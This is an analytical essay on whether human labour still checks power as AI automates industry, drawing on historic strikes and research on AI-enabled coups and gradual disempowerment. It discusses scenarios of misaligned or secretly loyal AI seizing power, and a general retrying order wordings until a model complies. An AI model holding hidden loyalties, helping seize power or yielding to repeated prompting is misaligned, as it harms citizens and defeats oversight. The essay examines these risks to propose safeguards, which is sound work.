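A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Gold matters in electronics, but most of it goes into jewellery, coins and bars, so chip makers could outbid the other buyers for a long time. Silver is a more serious problem because industry already uses about half of it. For metals in general, Part 1 finds that poorer ores would slow growth very little because mining is a small part of the economy. Even if copper mines needed three times as much equipment, the doubling time would barely change.

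Oil would run short much sooner. Building enough to quadruple the economy would use up most of the recoverable reserves, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Part 1 estimates that an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would take about 1.5 years to double at best, and one powered by nuclear plants about 1.4, before allowing for consumption or construction delays. Binder's August article puts the doubling time closer to two years than one.

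The robots themselves would use a manageable amount of electricity. At about 1 kilowatt each, 100 million of them would need 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average US consumption. The industries that supply them would need much more. A solar-powered industry can't double until its panels have generated as much energy as it took to make them, which takes roughly a year in a sunny place with current technology. So Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times of days or weeks would require very different sources of energy, or panels that take far less energy to make.

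### Permits

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the spread of robots but doubts that regulation could stop it. If one American state banned them, investors would build in a neighbouring state. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, and other governments would be more tempted every year to allow robots.

This argument is persuasive about a permanent worldwide ban but less so about delay, which could matter just as much if people used the time to make AI safer. A country that welcomed robot factories would still need advanced chips, and the countries that host the chip industry's chokepoints could refuse to export. Power lines, mines and reactors also take years to approve almost everywhere, and any delay to power lines would add to the four years Binder allows for electricity to double.

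A misaligned AI acting without permission would face a harder problem. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that people could see a conventional robot industry growing and attack it before it was complete. The paper therefore imagines an AI that first takes over one country through human puppets, then builds the robots there, perhaps underground, in about a year. Binder's figures make a year look much too short, at least for an industry that has to make its own chips and power plants. As with chip factories, the AI would probably do better to let companies build the robots openly for their own profit.

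### The last tasks

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers, because everyone who had lost a job elsewhere could move to that task. He expects that engineers would have found a way to automate it by then.

The arithmetic is right if all the displaced workers can learn the task and live near enough to do it. Plugging in cables might meet those conditions, especially with an AI giving instructions through an earpiece. Maintaining lithography machines probably wouldn't, unless the AI had already acquired the experts' tacit knowledge. Without that knowledge, Jones and Tonetti's weak links would slow growth long before the 20-fold limit.

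Even if Binder is right, the economy would still depend on human labour during the boom he describes. Once production had grown 20-fold, the entire workforce would be doing the one task that machines couldn't, and a general strike would stop production. An AI that accepted today's level of production would be in a stronger position, because it would need only a twentieth of those workers and could choose the most obedient.

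## Strikes that stopped governments

The last human workers in the boom Binder describes could stop production by going on strike, but strikes by essential workers have a mixed record. A strike by German workers helped defeat a military coup in 1920, and one by power workers helped bring down Northern Ireland's government in 1974. US air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981 and Venezuelan oil workers who did so in 2002–03 lost their jobs.

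### Germany, March 1920

Early on 13 March 1920, a brigade of about 5,000 soldiers occupied the government quarter of Berlin. The government had ordered the brigade to disband because the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent the troops in, and Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. Nearly all the army's senior commanders refused to defend the elected ministers, who fled.

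On his way out, the government's press chief gave Arnold Brecht, a Chancellery official, a call for a general strike to pass on to the newspapers. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) recalls telephoning his brother to ask what he would do in Brecht's place. His brother didn't know, but said he would fill his bathtub, because the worst part of a strike was losing the water supply.

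The main unions backed the call that afternoon. By Monday 15 March the strike had spread from Berlin to the rest of the country. *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021) puts the number of strikers at 12 million. Trains, post and telephone exchanges stopped. As the strike took hold in Berlin, buses and underground trains had stopped running by noon and the city was dark by evening, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history, reports that gas, water and electricity were all cut off.

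Kapp first offered the unions a share in his government, but Carl Legien, who led the largest federation, refused. Kapp then threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution, and soldiers in several towns fired on strikers. The strike held, and on 17 March Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up. Their brigade in Berlin could occupy ministries but couldn't run a railway. It had one soldier for every 2,400 strikers, though other army units had also sided with the two men.

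The central bank also refused to hand over the soldiers' pay, and most senior officials refused to work for Kapp. Brecht, who was one of those officials, gives equal credit to the workers, the officials and the plotters' poor preparation. He may be generous to the officials, but Schneider also describes their refusal. It is hard to say whether the strike alone would have succeeded, because everything happened within five days.

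The unions kept the strike going until 23 March to demand the nationalisation of key industries, a purge of reactionary officials and a say in forming governments. The restored government promised to take these demands into account but largely failed to do so. Schneider concludes that the unions were strong enough to defeat a coup but too weak to carry out their own programme.

German unions did not attempt a general strike when Hitler took power in 1933. Schneider blames mass unemployment, the split between socialists and communists, and resignation before an opponent who seemed overwhelming. With about six million Germans out of work, employers could easily have replaced many strikers. Hitler had also taken office legally. Brecht points out that officials were defending the constitutional president during the Kapp Putsch of 1920, but in 1933 the president had appointed the new chancellor.

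### Northern Ireland, May 1974

In January 1974, an Executive took office in Northern Ireland in which unionists and nationalists shared power. Unionists were mostly Protestant and wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists were mostly Catholic and wanted a united Ireland. The Executive's parties also planned a Council of Ireland with the government in Dublin, which many unionists saw as a step towards unification. In the British general election that February, unionists who opposed the arrangement won 51% of Northern Ireland's vote and those who supported it won 13%, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

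The Ulster Workers' Council, a small group of militant Protestant trade unionists, called a strike for 15 May. But Anderson (1994), in *Fourteen May Days*, writes that an overwhelming majority of workers went to work on the first morning. At Belfast's shipyard, the largest employer, support came mainly from a couple of hundred scaffolders.

The decisive action was at the power stations, where workers cut the electricity supply to 60% of normal by lunchtime, and factories sent their staff home. Protestant paramilitary groups caused much of the remaining stoppage by blocking roads and threatening people who stayed at work. Anderson therefore calls it a lock-out rather than a strike.

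Ernest Baird, a politician who sided with the strikers, had told Northern Ireland's Assembly the day before that the region used about 725 megawatts and that the power workers would begin by cutting supply to about 400. He said that John Hume, the minister who had to ration the remainder, would be to blame if homes or hospitals suffered. Baird also said that industry used at most a third of the electricity, which meant that everyone else used at least 480 megawatts. Homes, farms and hospitals would therefore have been at least 80 megawatts short even if Hume had cut off every factory.

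The supply soon fell much further, with generation at about a third of normal on 20 May, according to Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. The next day, Hume (1974) told the Assembly that only two power stations were still running and that either half of the divided grid could collapse at any moment.

Britain had plenty of soldiers in Northern Ireland but too few people who could run a power station. PRONI (1974), a file in Northern Ireland's public records, records that the army prepared troops to move into the stations at 48 hours' notice instead of the planned seven days. When the idea of using troops became public, middle managers at two of the main stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if the troops came in. Melaugh counts power-station managers and technicians among the groups who opposed the strike, so some of the managers who kept the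 army out may also have disliked the strike.

It is disputed whether the army was also unwilling. A partisan article in the Anarchist Library, *When British army chiefs refused to obey orders*, calls the officers' conduct a virtual mutiny and argues that army engineers might have kept some of the power on. This is possible, but ministers had heard on 18 May that the army couldn't run the stations by itself, and the managers' declaration gives a simpler reason for not trying.

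British governments had used troops this way before. In December 1949, servicemen took over three London power stations after 1,300 manual workers walked out, according to Papers Past's *Servicemen Take Over London Power Stations; Men on Strike*. Technicians, draughtsmen and accountants had volunteered to keep the stations running until the servicemen arrived. By 1970, power stations had become far larger and more complicated. In a parliamentary debate that year, an MP who knew the industry suggested that troops couldn't run a modern 2,000-megawatt station (Hansard, 1970).

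On 27 May the army took over 21 petrol stations. The strike leaders replied that the army could now supply everything else too, including bread and milk, and that the largest power station would close at midnight. The next day the head of the Executive, Brian Faulkner, asked the British government to talk to the strikers. When it refused, he and his unionist colleagues resigned, and the Executive collapsed. The leaders called off the strike on 29 May, although they hadn't won the new elections they wanted.

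A small number of power workers, backed by armed groups, overrode the elected majority that supported the Executive and had won the last Assembly vote by 44 to 28. Most unionist voters, however, had already rejected the arrangement at the polls. Workers can use their control of the electricity supply against a democracy as well as against a coup.

### US air traffic controllers, August 1981

About 13,000 of roughly 17,000 US air traffic controllers walked out on 3 August 1981, demanding higher pay and a 32-hour week. Federal law banned them from striking. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Most stayed out, and he dismissed more than 11,000. Later that year, their union lost its legal right to represent controllers.

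The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran air traffic control, had planned for a strike well in advance. It staffed the towers and control centres with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 people from the armed forces. Together they made up only about a third of the normal workforce, so the agency also limited flights at 22 of the busiest airports and held planes on the ground until there was room for them in the air. Airlines flew more than half their usual flights in the first days and around three quarters soon afterwards. The controllers needed the airlines' pilots to stop flying, but the pilots kept working.

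Airlines lost tens of millions of dollars a day at first, and the government took nearly ten years to bring staffing back to normal. The effect on safety is harder to judge. The union cited 481 near misses in the first year, but that number means little without a count from a normal year, and the union had a strong incentive to describe flying as dangerous.

The government could withstand this disruption because the harm built up slowly. A flight that leaves three hours late, or not at all, is a nuisance to its passengers. If the planes had to fly and couldn't land without controllers, Reagan could not have given the strikers anything close to 48 hours to return to work.

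### Venezuela's oil industry, 2002–03

Opponents of Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez began a general strike on 2 December 2002 to force him from office or into an early election. Nearly half of the roughly 40,000 workers at PDVSA, the state oil company, joined, led by many of its managers and engineers. PDVSA earned most of the country's export revenue. Its output fell from around 3 million barrels a day to a low of a few hundred thousand, and drivers queued for hours for petrol.

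Chávez held out for two months. He imported fuel and sent the armed forces to take over tankers whose crews had anchored them in protest. Employees who had stayed, many of them manual workers, restarted wells and refineries with help from retired staff, contractors and soldiers. The strike faded in February 2003. By then the government had begun dismissing strikers, and it eventually dismissed more than 18,000.

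Breaking the strike was much more damaging than it had been in the United States. Venezuela's economy was over 25% smaller in the first quarter of 2003 than a year earlier, and it shrank by almost 8% over the whole year. PDVSA also lost much of its technical expertise, which contributed to its long decline, although underinvestment and price controls also did a lot of harm. Chávez stayed in power until he died in 2013. A ruler who cares more about keeping power than about the economy can therefore break a strike that a more cautious government would settle.

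### Coal, oil and the number of workers

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist at Columbia University, argues in his book *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that workers' power over governments has depended heavily on the fuel those governments used. In the late 19th and early 20th centuries, industrial countries ran on coal. Large numbers of miners dug it underground, where supervisors could rarely watch them, and trains carried it to the cities along a few main routes. Together, miners, railway workers and dockers could cut off a country's energy. Mitchell thinks this power helped workers win the vote, unions and social insurance.

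Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, and they worked above ground in full view of managers. Pumps and pipelines replaced many of the people who had moved coal. Tankers could change course at sea, so buyers affected by a strike in one port or country could often turn to another supplier. Mitchell also argues that governments understood the political advantage, and that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its coal miners.

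In early 1974, striking British miners reduced electricity supplies so much that industry went down to a three-day week, and the government called an election and lost power. In 1984–85 the miners struck for a year and lost. Nicholas Jones' *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike* describes oil-fired stations running beyond their rated capacity during the second strike, some of them overdue for overhaul. But the government also needed the stations' staff to keep working. Leaders of the power unions privately told the head of the electricity board that they feared for their own moderate leadership if the miners' left-wing leaders won. If the power workers had sided with the miners, the miners might have won even though the stations could burn oil.

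Historians dispute how much of workers' power came from the fuel itself. Oil workers have also been extremely powerful at times. In late 1978, strikers in Iran cut the country's oil production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to a small fraction of that, and the Shah fled within weeks. Kaveh Ehsani, who studies Iranian oil workers, argues that histories of the industry have overlooked its workforce. Dependence on coal didn't guarantee that workers would win. British unions lost the general strike of 1926 even though the country depended almost completely on coal, and German coal miners didn't stop Hitler. Organisation, unemployment and the law seem to have mattered at least as much as the fuel.

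Workers also gained new points at which they could interrupt the energy supply. The University of Glasgow's *Energy in History* describes how British electricity workers, concentrated in a few large coal-fired stations, could cause rolling blackouts just by refusing overtime and following every rule to the letter. Oil tankers at sea can sail to another port, but a city still needs drivers to bring fuel from the refinery. In Northern Ireland, the strike leader Harry Murray thought oil was a better weapon than electricity. He got the idea when tanker drivers refused to supply Londonderry after the IRA, a republican armed group, hijacked one of their vehicles, and the city's gas began to run low.

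Mitchell's argument is therefore more convincing about shipping crude oil across the world than about the last few miles of delivery. The switch to oil reduced the number of people who could stop the supply, but in some places this smaller group could stop it just as quickly.

### When refusing to work succeeds

A strike's success seems to depend most on whether the people left at work can provide a service that the ruler can tolerate. A country can run for months on half its usual flights, but it may not last a fortnight on half its usual electricity. The number of strikers is a poor guide to whether they will win. In Northern Ireland, a fairly small group in the power stations did more than the hundreds of thousands of people who worked elsewhere, while 13,000 air traffic controllers failed.

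Whether a government can replace strikers depends partly on who else has their skills. The supervisors who filled in for striking air traffic controllers under Reagan had mostly been controllers themselves. British ministers had nobody to replace the power-station managers, so a few signatures on a declaration mattered more than thousands of troops. Strikers who want to prevent replacement therefore need the grade above them to support them, or at least to refuse to cover for them.

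Strikers can stop nearly all production and still lose, as in Venezuela, if the ruler can replace them before the damage becomes unbearable. Fast damage helps strikers, but it also turns people against them. During a slowdown by British power workers in 1970, Time's *Dark Days in Great Britain* attributed several deaths to the shortage, including those of three hospital patients whose equipment arrived too late because lifts had stalled. Doctors and dentists turned electricity workers away. The Ulster strikers tried to limit such anger by issuing permits for essential services, and by the end many Protestants blamed the Executive for the hardship.

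Strikers also have to act together. German socialists and communists disliked each other intensely in 1920, but the communists, the Christian unions and the civil servants' federation all joined the strike within three days of the first call. The American controllers, by contrast, struck alone. In Northern Ireland, paramilitaries threatened workers whom the organisers couldn't persuade, so a successful stoppage doesn't prove that most workers supported it.

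Force helps a ruler against strikers less than it might seem. Kapp lost even though he was willing to shoot strikers, and Reagan won without shooting anyone. Soldiers are most useful when they can do the strikers' work or protect others who will. But Kapp's government lasted only five days, so its fall doesn't rule out that a regime could break a strike by arresting workers' families or shooting a few operators in each control room.

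We can't tell from four famous strikes how often refusal succeeds, and it is easy to find reasons for an outcome afterwards. A second strike in Northern Ireland, in 1977, is a better test because the region and much of the leadership were the same. This time the power workers didn't join, and the strike failed. PRONI's *Lessons from the Strike* (1977), an official review, says the authorities had prepared for the most intense of their three levels of crisis, but events stayed at the mildest. This is good evidence that the power stations had been decisive in 1974, though the authorities were also better prepared the second time.

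In 1974, British ministers had no substitute for the managers who ran the power stations. An AI system that could run a power station would give a government that substitute, so it would no longer need the managers if they refused to work.

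## Soldiers and officials in a seizure of power

A ruler who no longer needed power-station managers would still need soldiers to guard the stations and officials to collect taxes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need too. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, any of whom can refuse. Someone whose AI systems did all this work and obeyed nobody else wouldn't need to persuade anyone to cooperate.

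The argument concerns AI far more capable than today's. It would outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about coups by heads of state, military commanders and the heads of AI companies, so the main problem is misuse. But a plotter might unknowingly rely on misaligned AI systems, which could help with the coup and later seize power for themselves.

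### How a minority of an army can win

According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, each usually of several hundred soldiers, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how. In Singh's account, soldiers badly want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and occupy important buildings to make the claim believable. Some gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

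A simple model shows what the plotters are trying to change. Suppose a commander thinks the coup will succeed with probability $q$. Being on the winning side is worth $w$ to him, being on the losing side costs him $l$, and joining has a further cost $c$ because he thinks the coup is wrong. He does better by joining than by resisting if

$$qw-(1-q)l-c>(1-q)w-ql$$

which simplifies to

$$q>\frac12+\frac{c}{2(w+l)}$$

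A commander without scruples joins as soon as he thinks the plot is more likely to succeed than fail, even if he dislikes the plotters. A commander whose $c$ is half of $w+l$ joins only if he is more than 75% sure of success, and one whose $c$ is as large as $w+l$ never joins.

Robots that simply obeyed the plotter would occupy the capital without making this calculation, however poor the chances looked. Seeing them there would raise $q$ for every human commander. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of a country's military AI systems, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

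Holding power takes many more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. A plotter with a few thousand robot soldiers would be in much the same position as Kapp in 1920 if the country still needed people to run its trains and power stations. A plotter could well have enough robot soldiers years before having enough robot workers, since a few thousand robots might be enough to take a capital, while replacing a country's manual workers would take millions. However, most coups don't provoke a general strike, and if people keep going to work, the plotter doesn't need to replace them.

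### From partial automation to a coup

Forethought describes a scenario in which a country automates its army for ordinary reasons. A rival is buying autonomous weapons, so generals feel they have to buy them quickly too. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Later he gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out. Davidson says it might be completely legal under current US law to program such robots to follow the president's instructions.

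The robots could also have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might replace its engineers with obedient AI systems, then tell them to make the next generation of models appear to serve everyone but be loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to its successor, and one of them might eventually control weapons that the army had tested and approved. Alternatively, a group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over the army's robots. This would be easier if one AI company had designed most of the robots, because they would probably share the same flaws.

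A plotter who could build a private force in secret would not need the army's robots. Today this takes many people a long time, and somebody would notice. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company that already owns automated factories orders them to make thousands of small drones. This seems less far-fetched than a secret industry that could replace the AI production chain, because drones for one attack on one capital could use chips and motors bought on the open market and would not need to be replaced. The factories would have to exist first, though, and a government could inspect them.

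Automating the civil service would also let a head of state use the many legal powers that governments rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a president could audit every opponent's taxes and prosecute every minor offence by a critical newspaper. Automation would also remove the officials who now delay improper instructions or tell journalists about them. Forethought is especially concerned about automating bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

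Desk work is easier to automate than soldiering, so a ruler could probably replace officials before soldiers. If AI systems loyal to Kapp had run the ministries and paid his soldiers, he could have done without the officials and central bankers who refused to help him.

Forethought argues that after a coup, the new ruler could use AI workers to make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. The ruler could then replace even the people who had helped with the coup, who would be the last group able to demand anything in return. How soon AI could make a strike ineffective depends on the job. A strike by tax inspectors might fail within hours, while a strike by power line crews could still cut off electricity to the presidential palace.

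### Whether soldiers refuse

Forethought says people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. But it also cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in nearly all of them soldiers must have obeyed illegal orders. A single refusal may also achieve little. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and his troops went in.

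Soldiers are a better check in established democracies. Davidson says American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same. In the model above, that means a high $c$ and a low $q$.

A recent test came in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Special forces broke windows to get in. Their commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, but the troops didn't do it. They neither obeyed fully nor refused outright, and their slowness gave parliament time to vote. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

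One objection to Forethought's argument is that elections and courts don't rest on labour alone. The South Korean case partly supports this. The lawmakers stopped Yoon by voting, not by withholding their work. The vote let every soldier and official know, at the same moment, which side was lawful and which side everyone else would probably take. But this worked because the soldiers could still choose a side. Robot soldiers would not have responded to the vote unless somebody had built them to.

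Engineers could try to build military robots that refuse unlawful orders. Such robots might refuse more reliably than a frightened 19-year-old soldier, whose family can also be threatened. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Forethought wants similar rules for military AI but expects resistance, because people may not trust a weapon to decide which orders are legal. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may also disagree about what the law is, and a commander could use AI to draft a legal justification that the robots would accept.

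Robots that run copies of the same model will also tend to obey or refuse together. A general with a private copy of the army's AI could try one wording of a treasonous order after another until the AI obeyed, then give that wording to every robot. He couldn't do this with a colonel, who might report him after the first attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of working, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. A very high refusal rate is therefore little protection unless somebody else sees the failed attempts. Forethought recommends that AI developers log and review how people use their systems, and that the systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

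### The people behind a drone

Military drones still depend on many people who could refuse to take part. The U.S. Air Force says the basic crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, is a pilot and a sensor operator. But keeping one Reaper patrol going took about 170 people when the Air Force also flew the older MQ-1, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, writes that these people come from more than 30 Air Force career fields. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists a crew of 30 for the video and a maintenance team of 55.

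The Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, needed about 260 people per patrol, about 160 of whom analysed its images. If AI did all the analysis, about 100 people would remain. Losing the analysts would weaken the check on misuse more than losing the same number of other staff, because the analysts see what the drone is watching. A mechanic who services the engine may never find out that the drone has been following an opposition leader.

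Small drones need far fewer people. In Ukraine, a few soldiers can attack with explosive drones that cost several hundred dollars each. For a coup that lasts a day, a plotter could use a stockpile of these drones and wouldn't need the staff to run a permanent patrol.

The war has also shown how far machines can replace infantry. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region without sending in soldiers. Flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives attacked the position, and the surviving Russians surrendered when another robot approached. A drone guided them to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner. Ukrainian troops later reported that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for about six weeks, with breaks for servicing and reloading.

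These accounts come from the units involved, which have good reason to advertise their successes. People still steered the machines from a distance and repaired them afterwards. The robots removed the need for someone to stand in the most dangerous place, which helps an army short of infantry more than it helps a coup plotter, whose problem is usually whether soldiers are willing to act rather than the danger they face. An operator at a screen can refuse to fire on a crowd just as a soldier in the street can, though a plotter needs fewer operators and can choose them more carefully.

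Robots may be less suited to controlling a city than to taking a trench. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, argues that democracy spread partly because guns made large numbers of ordinary soldiers decisive, and that robot soldiers could reverse this. One commenter replies that governments hold territory with riflemen, police and the population's acceptance. On this view, no number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel nearly everyone. Another commenter points out that pikes, longbows and guns had broken the dominance of armoured horsemen by about 1500, long before most countries became democracies.

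The history does look too neat, but the reply about occupation depends on rulers needing human workers and soldiers, which AI might change. A ruler who needs people to work in the mines can't kill them all, but mining robots could remove that need. Robots might also carry out a massacre that human soldiers might refuse to commit. Until AI has replaced both workers and soldiers, a population that won't cooperate remains a serious obstacle.

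### Watching a population

A ruler who knows who is organising resistance needs less force to stop it, but finding out used to take a great many people. By 1988, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the archive that kept its files. East Germany had about 16.4 million people, so there was one Stasi employee for every 180 people, and one employee or collaborator for every 59. At the same ratios, the United States would need about 1.9 million employees and 3.9 million collaborators.

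AI could do much of the listening and reading. Suppose a government could record 10,000 words a day from each of 340 million people, and a small language model could read a million words for 15 cents. Reading everything would cost about $510,000 a day. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, it would produce 340,000 false alarms, and if an officer could clear ten a day, the government would need 34,000 officers on duty to clear them all. At one false alarm per 100 people, it would need 340,000. Even that is far below 1.9 million, and more accurate software would reduce the number much further.

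The best evidence on what AI surveillance has actually done comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined reports of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* puts the data at 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts of all kinds. Their first question was whether unrest leads police to buy more of the technology. They estimated

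$$AI_{i,t+1}=\beta\,Unrest_{it}+\alpha_t+\gamma_i+\delta_tX_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $AI_{i,t+1}$ is what the police in prefecture $i$ bought in the quarter after the unrest. The terms $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_i$ remove nationwide changes over time and lasting differences between prefectures, $\delta_tX_i$ allows for local conditions such as the size of the economy, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains unexplained. The estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.2, so a rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) was followed by a rise in purchases of a fifth of a standard deviation. When Beraja and colleagues used only the unrest that they could predict from the weather, the effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

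Beraja and his colleagues then examined whether facial-recognition AI reduced unrest. Weather that makes protests more likely had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more of the technology. Purchases by other parts of government showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the difference arose simply because these prefectures were richer or more modern. The evidence is still indirect, as the researchers acknowledge. The protest data also come from news reports, so if the same prefectures became better at censorship, the data would show fewer protests even if the actual number hadn't changed.

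Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police agencies that had bought more facial-recognition AI afterwards hired fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. AI seems to have replaced some of the people who did surveillance and changed the work of others, but officers still have to make arrests. Slower hiring also doesn't mean that the police shrank. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability so far mainly to AI.

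The Stasi's failure in 1989 suggests that information isn't enough to keep a regime in power. The Stasi knew a great deal about the East German opposition, but about 70,000 people still marched through Leipzig on 9 October. The authorities had thousands of armed men ready, but nobody in charge that evening would give the order to shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance might have let the police arrest the organisers months earlier, but it wouldn't have made anyone willing to give that order.

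### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting companies and going on strike. Governments and companies also need people's labour and thought, so they can't neglect people completely. The second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has depended on human labour and thought.

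On one account, companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI takes over the work, households lose wages and companies have less reason to make what households want. Governments raise more of their money from taxes on AI profits and less from people's earnings, which weakens their incentive to represent citizens. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion in AI's favour. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes replacing them even more attractive.

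None of this requires a jump in AI capabilities or a conspiracy, and it could look like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

History only partly supports the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved people but gave them no say. Workers gain influence from being needed only if they can withhold their work. People can also have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that pensioners rely on institutions that workers built and still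 sustain, but that would still mean influence may last for some time after the work has ended.

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its people less. Forethought also makes this comparison, noting that governments funded by natural resources rather than taxes tend to become less accountable. But Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and stayed a democracy. It already had strong institutions and still needed Norwegians to go to work, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a country that needed hardly anyone to work.

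US workers' share of income has fallen only modestly despite decades of automation, so it shows little sign yet of gradual disempowerment. Automation could weaken a country's defences against a coup earlier, because those defences depend on particular jobs. If AI already ran the ministries, power stations and railways for ordinary commercial reasons, a plotter would have no staff there left to replace. AI that faithfully obeyed the law wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, since every step might be legal. Kulveit and his colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

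### Keeping some posts human

Most of Forethought's proposals aim to prevent any one person from controlling too much AI. Military officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still have to give orders through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could be allowed to act only after several people had approved an order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Weapons would have a remote off-switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgement. Independent auditors would search models and their training data for secret loyalties.

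Forethought also suggests buying military AI from several companies, so that one company's secretly loyal systems couldn't carry out a coup alone. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a small part of an army can be enough to seize power. Suppose each company's systems have an independent 10% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. With one supplier, the plotter has a 10% chance of controlling the whole robot army. With three equal suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance of controlling at least a third of the army is $1-0.9^3$, or 27%. Splitting the army therefore helps only if the other systems resist, and makes a coup more likely if they stand by.

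Another of their proposals, which they call more speculative, partly deals with this. Autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens. They could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems, but only the human army could respond to an uprising by people. Loyal robots could then legally fight disloyal ones. The rule would also be a relatively small disadvantage in a war with a rival power, because the army could still automate its forces abroad. Its weakness is that it mostly exists in software, which a hacker or the developer could change. Human soldiers at home would be a second safeguard, but only if they had the numbers and weapons to stop the robots.

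*Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone (writing as jesswhittles), extends the idea of reserving jobs for humans beyond the army. She suggests asking whether some kinds of work in politics, the economy and infrastructure should stay human so that humanity keeps important kinds of power. This differs from protecting jobs for the workers' sake, because it would matter very much which jobs remained. She adds that a basic income would give people without jobs money but not power, and that society may need ways to hold power that don't depend on work. She offers these as quick thoughts and doesn't name particular jobs.

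The earlier cases suggest that a job would qualify only if the person doing it could stop something important and couldn't be replaced quickly. Grid dispatchers, the soldiers who guard a capital and the staff who count votes seem good candidates. Judges' clerks and translators probably wouldn't qualify, however skilled they are.

A human who holds the post may also have little real power. An officer who approves 300 AI recommendations a day will soon stop reading them, and one who sees only what the AI shows him can't tell when to object. Keeping a human in the post would help more if the officer had independent information and enough time to use it.

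How people are chosen matters as much as the number of posts. If 20% of officers would approve an unlawful order, and the robots needed approval from five officers chosen at random, all five would approve about once in 3,000 attempts. If the president could appoint all five, they might approve it every time.

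## Biological weapons and the need for skilled hands

A coup needs many people to go along with it, most of whom need no unusual skill. A biological attack might need very few people, but they would have to do laboratory work that usually takes years to learn. An AI model that could teach anyone to do this work would remove much of that obstacle.

### What earlier programmes achieved

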